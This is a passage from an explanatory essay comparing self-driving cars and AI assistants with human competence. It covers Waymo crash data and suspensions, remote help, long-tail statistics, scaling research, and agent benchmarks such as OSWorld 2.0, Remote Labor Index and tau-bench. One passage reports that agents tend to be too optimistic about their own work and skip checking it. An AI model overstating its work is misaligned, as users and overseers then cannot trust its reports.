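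The rides are numerous but confined to a small part of the country. Waymo's filings to California's Public Utilities Commission grew from covering 1,796 census tracts in the second quarter of 2026 to 6,298 in the third, after the commission approved an expansion. Hubbard warns that the larger number reflects the area Waymo reports on, not where it gives rides.

In the cities where it operates, Waymo has also had trouble with conditions that most drivers handle. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists several. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars after some passed school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. In May 2026, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. On the Fourth of July, its cars disrupted traffic around San Francisco's fireworks.

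CNN also collected hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that most rides are uneventful. With hundreds of thousands of rides a week, hundreds of incidents could occur even if most rides are uneventful. Without a count of similar mistakes by human drivers, the list can't show that the cars make more of them than people do.

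Snow is the largest gap in the evidence. Waymo says that the cities in its safety comparison have no appreciable snowfall. Denver does get snow, and Waymo opened its service there to the public in September 2026, so the coming winter should better show whether the cars can cope with snow.

### The freeway suspensions

Waymo began giving driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Before the launch, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told reporters that freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

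In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars in Arizona and California failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. One couple told CBS News that their robotaxi sped up through a construction zone while police chased it. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Potter writes that the company's report to the federal government described more than a dozen drives into closed work zones. Waymo began returning to freeways at the end of July.

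Waymo's repair didn't fix the problem. After the two incidents in early November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the DMV said the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. They are more worrying than the incidents in May because, although a company would expect to find problems in a new service, Waymo had already identified this one and spent more than two months off the freeways before it recurred.

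The DMV set no end date. It wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations before it reviews whether they can return. In mid-November the ban was in force and Waymo hadn't said when it expected to resume. The company was still testing on freeways outside California with trained staff behind the wheel.

In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, said the suspension will probably hurt Waymo most on airport trips, because freeways are the natural route to many airports. Passengers can still reach San Francisco's airport on ordinary streets, but the trip is unpleasant. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in the same article that the cars are safer than human drivers but often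 can't understand context. A human driver who sees cones, floodlights and people in orange vests knows that the road is closed, even if one cone has fallen over.

None of this contradicts the crash figures, which cover only ordinary streets. Waymo also said its November encounters with construction zones involved no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have counted as crashes on any road. Crash figures therefore miss some driving that most people wouldn't want on the freeway, such as regularly entering closed work zones without hitting anyone.

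### Help from a distance

According to Senator Markey's office, remote staff's help for robotaxis includes approving or clarifying how to handle a confusing situation. An agent might tell a car that the lane ahead is blocked and that it may go around.

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Waymo, Tesla and five other companies in February 2026 to ask how many remote assistance workers they used, where they were and what they could do. Waymo replied that its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The agents work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a team in the United States that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a car remotely, and only if the car has stopped.

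About 70 agents, including that team, are on duty at any time, and Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 cars in February (Waymo 2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, too few to be secretly driving the fleet. But the cars often need the agents' help. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would need help more than once a week.

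The rate was the same in the second quarter, so the cars show no sign yet of becoming more independent, although two quarters are too few to establish a trend. Most passengers will rarely notice the stops. Waymo's average California ride is 4.25 miles, so about one ride in 48 will include a stop if the stops are spread evenly over all its driving.

The average workload is also light, since the California stops come to about 73 an hour, or roughly one for each of 70 agents. But many cars can need help at once. If 1,000 cars requested help within a few minutes and each request took an agent one minute, 70 agents would need over 14 minutes to answer them all, and the cars at the back of the queue would block traffic while they waited.

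Something similar happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent thousands of requests to a small staff, who couldn't answer them all. CBS News lists the outage among the occasions when the company's software struggled, with robotaxis shutting down. The outage made driving only slightly harder for each human driver. California drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a stop sign, and most did so without help.

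The remote agents also make the crash record harder to interpret. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that robotaxis will have remote helpers whatever the companies hope, so the car and helper should be judged on whether they are safe enough together. That is the right test for a passenger or a regulator, but it doesn't show how close machines are to driving as people do, because the software and its human helpers together produced the 82% reduction in injury crashes. No published figure shows how the cars would perform without the helpers. They might crash more, or they might just get stuck more often.

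Human advice can also be wrong. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but his office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this. If a car follows bad advice, a person's mistake can cause a crash, and the crash figures don't separate such crashes from those caused by the car's own errors.

### Tesla's much thinner record

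Tesla also has to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, and that without mileage it is impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash. Tesla's robotaxi service began only in June 2025, so the 2021–2024 comparisons by Teoh and colleagues and by Jang don't include it.

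Even a total mileage figure from Tesla would need careful interpretation. The company started its Austin service with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene, so those miles do not show how the car performs on its own. Customers have driven many more miles using Tesla's supervised driving system, but these have the same problem, because a human driver is supposed to watch the road and correct the car's mistakes.

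Tesla's robotaxis are less independent in one respect than cars that need only remote guidance, because Tesla lets remote staff take the controls to drive a car out of trouble. The company's reports to NHTSA include crashes that happened while a remote staff member was driving. It would be unfair to blame the software's steering for those crashes.

Tesla's robotaxi record, including its handful of reported crashes, therefore doesn't prove whether cars with few sensors already drive more safely than people. Tesla is also well behind Waymo in geographic range, with service zones in four cities.

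| | Waymo | Tesla's robotaxis | Competent human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crashes per million miles on ordinary streets** | 1.28 that a person would probably report to police (2021–2024); 0.67 with an injury (to June 2026) | Unknown, because there is no usable public figure for driverless miles | Somewhat below the averages for all drivers, which are 4.06 reported to police and 3.77 with an injury |
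| **Range of conditions** | Parts of 13 to 15 US metropolitan areas; no driverless freeway rides as of mid-November 2026; little record in snow | Zones in Austin, Dallas, Houston and Miami | Almost any public road, including freeways, roadworks and unfamiliar cities, and snow with some care |
| **Independence from human help** | Stops for remote help about once every 200 miles in California | Remote staff can take the controls; how often they do is unknown | Drives alone and only occasionally asks for directions or calls for help |

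## Why rare situations are the hard part of driving

Waymo's cars can crash far less often than people and still drive into closed work zones, because a crash rate is an average and nearly all of a car's miles are ordinary. Suppose a car handles every situation perfectly except for one rare kind, which makes up one in 10,000 situations and which it always gets wrong. Its success rate is 99.99%, but if it meets a thousand situations a day, it fails once every ten days on average.

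Driving is hard to automate because of the *long tail*, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together are common. Engineers could fix a single kind. But if there were 10,000 kinds, each turning up once in a million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would wait about 83 years for any particular one, but would meet one or another about 120 times a year.

### An officer waves the car through a red light

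Suppose a police officer standing in a junction waves a self-driving car through a red light. Engineers usually divide driving into perception (what is there), prediction (what everyone will do next) and planning (what the car should do), and the car could fail at any of the three in this situation.

The perception software has to find the officer and read the gesture. The officer may be half hidden by a van or look like someone hailing a taxi, and the wave may be for the next lane. One misread camera image does little harm, because another follows a moment later. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the danger comes from a run of misread images, which is much rarer than a single error and so harder to catch in testing.

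Prediction software learns from ordinary junctions that cars with a green light go, but an officer directing traffic may tell those cars to stop. If the software predicts that they will keep coming, the self-driving car stays where it is. If it predicts that they will all stop, the self-driving car may pull out in front of a driver who hasn't noticed the officer.

The gesture may not even reach this stage. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of research models built at Waymo. The models receive the state of the traffic lights and, for each road user, a position, a heading, a speed and the dimensions of a box around it. These inputs describe the officer as a small box in the road and leave out the arms. The researchers deliberately limited the inputs, so the cars on the street may well use more.

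The planning software then has to break a rule that it should almost always follow. It can't just replace "never enter on red" with "go when someone waves", because the person waving may be a prankster. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives a similar example of a car running a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. The paper calls correctness "a concept defined by its exceptions". A planner that copies human drivers doesn't need the exceptions written down, but it needs recordings of people handling them, and those are scarce.

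### Why no list is complete

Even if a company added police officers and every other oddity its engineers could think of to its training data, the data could still miss many combinations of them. Ten kinds of weather and light, ten road layouts, ten obstacles and ten strange things that other people might do make 10,000 scenes. Some oddities also don't occur to anyone in advance. In 2023, for example, protesters in San Francisco discovered that they could disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood.

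A company can still estimate how much its list is missing. The method is named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good:

chance that the next situation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of situations seen)

This works because each logged situation can be treated as if it were the next one. It would have been new, given all the others, only if its kind appears once in the log. The share of logged situations that would have been new is therefore the number of kinds that appear once divided by the total number of logged situations. That share is a good estimate of the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind.

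Here is an example with invented numbers, for a fleet that logs its unusual encounters and later grows tenfold:

| | Small fleet | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual encounters logged | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 300 | 1,500 |
| Chance that the next encounter is of a new kind | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Unusual encounters a day | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| New kinds a day | 6 | 30 |

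Although each car now encounters new situations half as often, the company's fleet as a whole encounters five times as many a day. A growing fleet can therefore keep having strange incidents that make the news even while its cars are improving.

The estimate assumes that tomorrow's driving resembles the driving in the log, so it fails when a fleet moves to a snowy city. It also depends on what counts as a kind of situation. New kinds will turn up constantly if every officer's style of waving counts separately, but the styles are really one kind if the car can handle all of them after learning a few. Software that generalises better therefore faces a shorter tail of rare situations on the same streets. A new kind of situation doesn't always cause a failure, since a car may cope with an elephant by treating it as a large obstacle.

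### What miles without a failure can prove

Suppose a police officer has waved a self-driving car through a red light on 30 occasions, and the car responded correctly each time. Its failure rate in that situation could still be almost 10%, because a car that fails one time in ten would get through 30 attempts without a failure about 4% of the time.

After *n* miles (or attempts) without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. If a car fails with probability *p* in each mile, it gets through *n* miles without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3.

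In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the calculation is

*n* = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. If their death rate were the same as the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test for them.

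Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven itself about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but most of them came after it put the cars into service. That distance is also only enough if nobody has died. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

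The calculation treats the fleet as one unchanging driver, but Waymo keeps revising its software. An update that helps with school buses could make the car worse at something else, and data from before the update wouldn't show it. On the other hand, the 3/*n* rule gives the highest rate consistent with the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower, so a lack of proof that a car is safe isn't evidence that it is dangerous.

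### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the same difficulty as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. In his experience, "every single nine is the same amount of work", although each one removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before.

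This is why demonstrations mislead people. A car that fails on one trip in ten still gives a perfect demonstration on the other nine. Karpathy, for example, had what he remembers as a perfect ride in an early Waymo around 2014 and thought the technology was very close.

Karpathy guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from one failure in ten trips to one in 100,000 would take four more nines and roughly seven to ten years. This is only an illustration, because he didn't say whether his nines count trips, miles or something else. His rule that each nine takes the same amount of work was also an impression from the job, and he gave no measurements to support it.

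### The curse of rarity

One reason to expect each nine to be harder than the last is what Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity". To train a neural network, a program works out which small changes to the network would have improved its answer on each example in a batch, then applies the average of those changes. If only one example in a million contains anything useful about avoiding a crash, the other 999,999 add only noise to the average.

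Liu and Feng prove a version of this. Let ρ be the share of examples that matter for safety, and assume that the rest cancel out on average but are just as noisy. Then

variance using all the examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the ones that matter

When ρ is one in a million, the noise, measured as variance, is at least a million times greater. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the network would need about a million times as much data to get an equally clear signal. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

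The million shouldn't be taken literally, because the assumption about noise is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's settings are still close to random. Liu and Feng say they made that assumption mainly to simplify the analysis. The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to find the examples that matter and train on those. An earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), explains that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what successful avoidance looks like.

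The curse and the march of nines can both be right if companies keep speeding up their data collection. Each nine makes failures ten times rarer, so a fleet of fixed size would take ten times as long to encounter as many. Waymo's fleet has grown, and its total driverless mileage rose more than fivefold in the 18 months to June 2026. Liu and Feng wrote in 2024 that a large safety gap was one of the main reasons no Level 4 cars were commercially available. Waymo's crash record on city streets shows that companies can close that gap despite the curse, at least within operating limits.

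### How people handle what they have never seen

Most drivers have rarely or never had an officer wave them through a red light, but they would manage because they know what police do and why junctions have signals. They didn't learn either from driving. Sceptics think the long tail of rare situations is hard for self-driving cars because their software lacks this general understanding of the world and has to have seen something similar before.

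The usual evidence is how quickly people learn to drive. Liu and Feng say it takes under a hundred hours of training, but they cite no source. Baniodeh and colleagues trained their models on 447,000 hours of driving, at least 4,470 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the difference. A 17-year-old who starts driving lessons has been awake for about 100,000 hours and has spent many of them watching people and moving objects. If those hours are counted, the machine has only about four or five times as much data as the teenager. This weakens the claim that people learn thousands of times more efficiently, but it supports the sceptics' main point, because nearly all of the teenager's hours went into general understanding rather than driving.

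Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, give the example of a ball rolling down the sidewalk. A driver who sees it should slow down, because a child may run after it. They argue that mainstream AI systems lack this kind of common sense because they learn from collected data instead of from acting in the world. They compare fixing failures one at a time to whack-a-mole, since nobody knows what the next problem will be or what a fix might break. They also retell a story about an early captioning program that Karpathy wrote as a student. It captioned a photo of a statue "a man riding a horse down a street next to a building", missing only that the man and horse were bronze. The program is over ten years old, so the story is better evidence of how such mistakes arise than of what current systems can do.

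Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours, which he says AI components can't currently achieve. But human drivers don't achieve it either. At RAND's 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles comes to about 27 deaths per 100 million hours, and the total failure rate is higher because most driving failures don't kill anyone. A machine could therefore fall far short of his standard and still drive as well as people do.

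A car can also get by without understanding a scene if it notices that the scene is strange, because it can then stop and ask a person for help, as Waymo's cars do. On a city street, this often turns a possible crash into a delay, which may partly explain why the cars have a good safety record but often ask for help. It works less well on a freeway, where stopping is dangerous, and it doesn't work at all if the car fails to notice anything unusual about a closed lane.

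### Simulating what rarely happens

If too few rare events happen on the road, a company can simulate them. It can run the scene with the officer at the red light ten thousand times, varying the rain, the uniform and the inattentive drivers. This directly addresses the curse of rarity, because the company decides what share of the examples matter.

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. The simulator produces camera images and readings from lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo's cars use to measure distance. Most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, which limits them to the kinds of situations its cars have encountered. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection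 of videos, so Waymo can simulate a tornado or an elephant even if its cars have never encountered one.

But the simulated world has to behave like the real one. If simulated drivers always notice the officer, the car will learn to expect the same of real drivers, some of whom don't. Liu and Feng warn that such inaccuracies can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is and mislead its developers. Someone also has to request the right scenes or build a system that finds them.

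So far, Waymo has shown that it can generate these scenes, but not how much they improve its cars. Its low crash rate reflects everything the company does, and it hasn't separated out the new simulator's contribution. The Decoder lists a flooded residential area among the scenes the simulator can produce, yet Waymo's cars were still entering flooded streets three months after Waymo announced the simulator. The company may not have trained its cars on simulated floods by then, or the training may not have carried over to real ones.

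### Larger driving models

Another reply is that general competence will come from scale, as it did for language models. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that engineers can't write a rule for every situation, but that a single network trained on millions of hours of driving learns to respond sensibly to situations such as construction zones and emergency vehicles without anyone programming those responses.

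Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, the largest about 130 times the size of the smallest, to predict the next 11 seconds of traffic from the previous five. Prediction errors fell smoothly as the computing used for training increased. The best way to use ten times as much computing was to make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

The models then drove in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell with more computing. This matters because earlier studies had often found that models that predicted traffic better didn't drive better.

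The best models were also small, about a fiftieth the size of a language model trained with the same amount of computing. That eases Bouchard's worry that a car's computer might be too small, at least for this task. The models were limited by a shortage of data, and the researchers suggest that this may be because less common kinds of driving take so many examples to learn. Some of the data could come from watching other people drive. The models learned about as much from ten miles of observing another vehicle as from two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers.

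But the improvement may have a limit. The curves fit the results better with a constant added:

error = *a* × (computing)^*b* + constant

The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as computing grows, leaving the constant. Part of the constant is unavoidable, since even a perfect forecaster can't know which way a pedestrian will turn, but that part alone wouldn't make a car unsafe. The number of failed drives also seemed to level off, though some drives counted as failures only because the car's pace differed from the human driver's. The researchers suspect that the limited data and simplified inputs explain much of the constant, and they say they tested too narrow a range of computing to establish a law for driving performance.

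Newer work suggests that the training method matters as well as the amount of data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), models that learned by copying recorded drivers stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes, while models that learned by trial and error in the simulator collided much less. The choice of data can matter too. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates how much each type of driving data would improve a model's score, then adds whichever type helps most. This method beat the alternatives with up to 80% less data.

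All these results are averages from simulators or test scores, so they have the same weakness as an overall crash rate. Failures could halve across a thousand test scenes without any improvement in the one scene with a police officer. Having data on a type of scene doesn't guarantee that a car will handle it, either. The data that Baniodeh and colleagues used included construction zones, road closures and freeways, but the following year Waymo's cars still drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway. The cars may not run the models from that study, but Waymo evidently already had examples of these types of scene.

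### Driving models trained on language

The most direct answer to the sceptics is to give the car some general understanding. A model trained on much of the internet has processed many descriptions of police directing traffic, even if it has never driven past an officer. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the past decade went into basic perception and common sense, which language and vision models now provide ready-made. If someone waves a car down the road, he said, "you don't need to train for it".

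Karpathy agreed that the new models generalise better, but said they are still fallible and have many gaps, and that nobody knows how much they provide without further work. Liu and Feng are more hopeful. They call these models a promising way around the curse of rarity, but add that their tendency to make things up needs more study.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) uses 100 pairs of short simulated routes to test whether driving models have learned a skill or only the scenes they practised on. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination, but one adds something unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing or a completely blocked road (*BLUE*, 2026). Across seven recent models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes. The researchers confirmed that the routes were passable by having a program with full information about the scene drive them. A person would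 probably also do a little worse on the unfamiliar routes, but *Fail2Drive* attributes much of the drop to models relying on shortcuts and having no fallback when a plan fails.

*OpenLongTail* (2026) gives NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, a reasoning model for driving, extra training on rare events, some of them computer-generated. In simulation, the model had no collisions in work zones with two of the training mixes, but it collided in 12.5% of runs at complex intersections. Its overall collision rate was 5.6%, which could be as little as one crash in 18 runs, so the test can't show much about safety.

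Another design keeps the ordinary driving software and adds a second system for when it fails. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the second system detects trouble and proposes a response, and fixed rules determine whether the car may carry it out. This guards against language model hallucinations, but someone has to write the rules. If they forbid entering a junction on red, the car will stay where it is even when the second system has interpreted the officer's signals correctly.

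## How AI assistants compare with human assistants

In the 2010s, sceptics of human-level AI could point to the unimpressive AI assistants on most people's phones as well as to self-driving cars. In 2016, the philosopher Luciano Floridi called true AI "utterly implausible" in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, and distinguished it from the Siri on his phone and the Roomba in his living room. His example of the state of the art was Tay, a chatbot that picked up so much abusive language from Twitter users that Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. Floridi's view is closer to "never" than to "not soon", but people who only doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon could cite the same products.

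Ten years later, the complaint has shifted from assistants' inability to understand requests to their unreliability. Sifakis grants that today's agents can reserve a restaurant table or summarise a document, but says they provide only "low-reliability services".

### How a fixed list of commands fails

Engineers call the older assistants' prepared commands *intents*. Developers wrote sample phrases for each intent, and a program called a classifier scored how closely a request resembled them. If someone asked, "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" and the forecast intent scored highest, the software filled in that intent's blanks with "Leeds" and "tomorrow".

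If the person then asked, "And Thursday?", the assistant could have trouble, because the question has no verb or topic and so doesn't resemble any particular intent. The assistant treated each request as a new one unless a developer had written code to keep the last intent open and wait for another date. Developers did this for common cases, but they couldn't do it for every remark that might follow a forecast, so a question like "Will I need a coat, then?" would probably have failed.

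AI assistants failed at requests their developers hadn't foreseen because nobody had written routines for them. "If it's going to rain, move my run to the gym" requires a forecast, a calendar and a condition that connects them. The assistant might have had an intent, or routine for one kind of request, for the forecast and another for the calendar, but not one for the combination. An assistant with 100 intents has 9,900 ordered pairs, and no company was going to write a routine for each.

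Language models have removed most of these failures. A model receives the whole conversation as its input, so "And Thursday?" arrives with the question about Leeds, and the model can work out the coat and the gym without a routine for either. It still can't move the run if it has no access to the calendar. It may also do a simple job less reliably than the old software, because to set a timer the model now has to choose the right tool and fill in the right number.

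Amazon and Apple have been slow to rebuild their assistants around language models. Amazon released its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, to its first customers in early 2025. Apple promised in June 2024 that Siri would soon look up details in a user's messages and act inside apps, then postponed those features in March 2025. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the new Siri would rely on Google's Gemini models. Companies delay products for many reasons besides technical limits, so these delays are weak evidence of what language models can do.

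### Office work on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, allows a better comparison because it gives agents 108 jobs of the kind that a human assistant does all morning. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It has to read the company's guide, find the receipts in an email account, match them to charges on a bank statement, and look up an employee's details in a previous report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. It also has to notice an inconsistency in the evidence and ask the user about it before submitting the form.

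The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Programs do most of the scoring by checking the final state of the computer, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The strict score counts only tasks completed entirely correctly, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed.

When *OSWorld 2.0* was released in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Leading models had reached around 80% on the original OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived in the middle of a task, and didn't check their work, though they rarely had trouble clicking the right button. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task, which is not obviously cheaper than paying a person for an hour and a half.

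Scores have risen since June, but it's unclear by how much. According to the tracking site Steel.dev, Anthropic reported a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but it had modified the tasks and the grading, so this score isn't directly comparable with June's. Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, reported 28.25% for its own agent at under $16 a task. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but this is a partial score, which doesn't show how many tasks the model finished.

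The gap in competence between AI and human assistants is hard to state exactly, because nobody has published the strict score that a competent person would get. People can do the tasks, since two people completed each one while the researchers were checking it. But an office worker with one attempt at 27 checkpoints, and nobody to point out a missing account code, would surely fail some tasks too.

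### Projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has a demanding human standard. It collects 240 projects that people had done for money, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. They include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent gets the client's brief and the files that the freelancer worked from. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators vote on each project, with about 94% agreement.

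| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reported the last score in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), taking it from the index's leaderboard. Fable 5.2 was far ahead of the next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings, or one every three months.

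Some of the rise came from giving the agents more resources. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By the summer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts. These resources don't make the newer scores unfair, since freelancers also have proper tools, but they mean the models themselves improved less than the table suggests.

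An automation rate of 41.3% understates how well the agent compares with ordinary people, because on each project it competes with someone who does that kind of work for a living. A competent adult who tried all 240 projects would fail nearly all of them, because few people can model a ring, animate an advertisement and separate a singer's voice from the music. Full-range human-level behaviour requires only the ordinary adult's standard at each kind of task.

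The index is also easier than an assistant's job because it leaves out projects that require talking to the client, physical work or waiting months for a result. Much of a human assistant's work is finding out what the task is. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI argue that tasks in benchmarks like this are too self-contained for high scores to imply the full automation of a profession.

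In 2025, agents often failed in ways that a professional wouldn't. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the rejected projects were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, with some overlap. Some agents delivered videos that stopped early, or drawings in which a house changed shape from one view to the next. By July the work looked much better, but the Center for AI Safety said that none of the three Fable 5 examples it displayed was good enough for a client.

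### Getting the same job right every time

An employer can work around an assistant who never manages to book trains. An assistant who books them correctly nine times out of ten is harder to work with, because the employer has to check every ticket. A score based on one attempt at each task doesn't distinguish between the two.

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra introduced in 2024, does. A language model plays a customer who wants, say, to exchange a pair of shoes. The agent has to follow a written company policy and make the correct change in the shop's database. The researchers repeat each task and count how often the agent succeeds on all of its attempts. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half the tasks on a single attempt, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on eight attempts out of eight.

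Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 98% of telecom tasks and 89% of retail tasks on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which the customer may also have to do things such as restart a phone. But if every task were equally difficult, a model that completed 89% of tasks on one attempt would complete the same task eight times in a row only 39% of the time.

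AI assistants still fall well short of getting harder work right every time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

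That figure is consistent with two different assistants. If all the questions were equally hard, the model would be right on about 91% of individual attempts, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.625. At the other extreme, it might get the same 62.5% of the questions right every time and always get the rest wrong. The first assistant is right more often, but its user never knows which answers to check, whereas the second assistant's user could learn what not to ask it.

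### Errors that add up

At 99% success per step, an agent that can't recover from a slip finishes a twenty-step booking about 82% of the time, but a 100-step job only 37% of the time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If one wrong step ruins a job, an AI assistant would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time to finish 80% of 100-step jobs. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks when it did one thing at a time. An assistant that got each step right 99% of the time would finish only 4% of jobs that long.

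Human assistants make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them. An agent that caught half its mistakes in time would get through the 100 steps 61% of the time instead of 37%. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and fixing mistakes. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, which is why it added the critic.

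The scores don't fit this arithmetic very well, though it is a popular explanation for why agents fail. If Opus 4.8 had made independent slips across 27 checkpoints, a strict score of 20.6% would mean that it passed about 94% of the checkpoints, and its unfinished tasks would have been nearly complete. But its partial score of 54.8% means that it averaged only about 43% on the tasks it didn't finish. One early mistake can cost several checkpoints, which accounts for some of the difference, but the agent also seems to have been much more capable on some tasks than on others.

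The research organisation METR has data on the same question from a different set of tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on each task, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

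The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, like a radioactive atom's constant chance of decaying. If *h* is the 50% horizon, then

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting this to 80% gives *t* = 0.32 × *h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The table compares Ord's formula with a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two measured horizons.

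| Time the task takes a person | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the curve through METR's figures |
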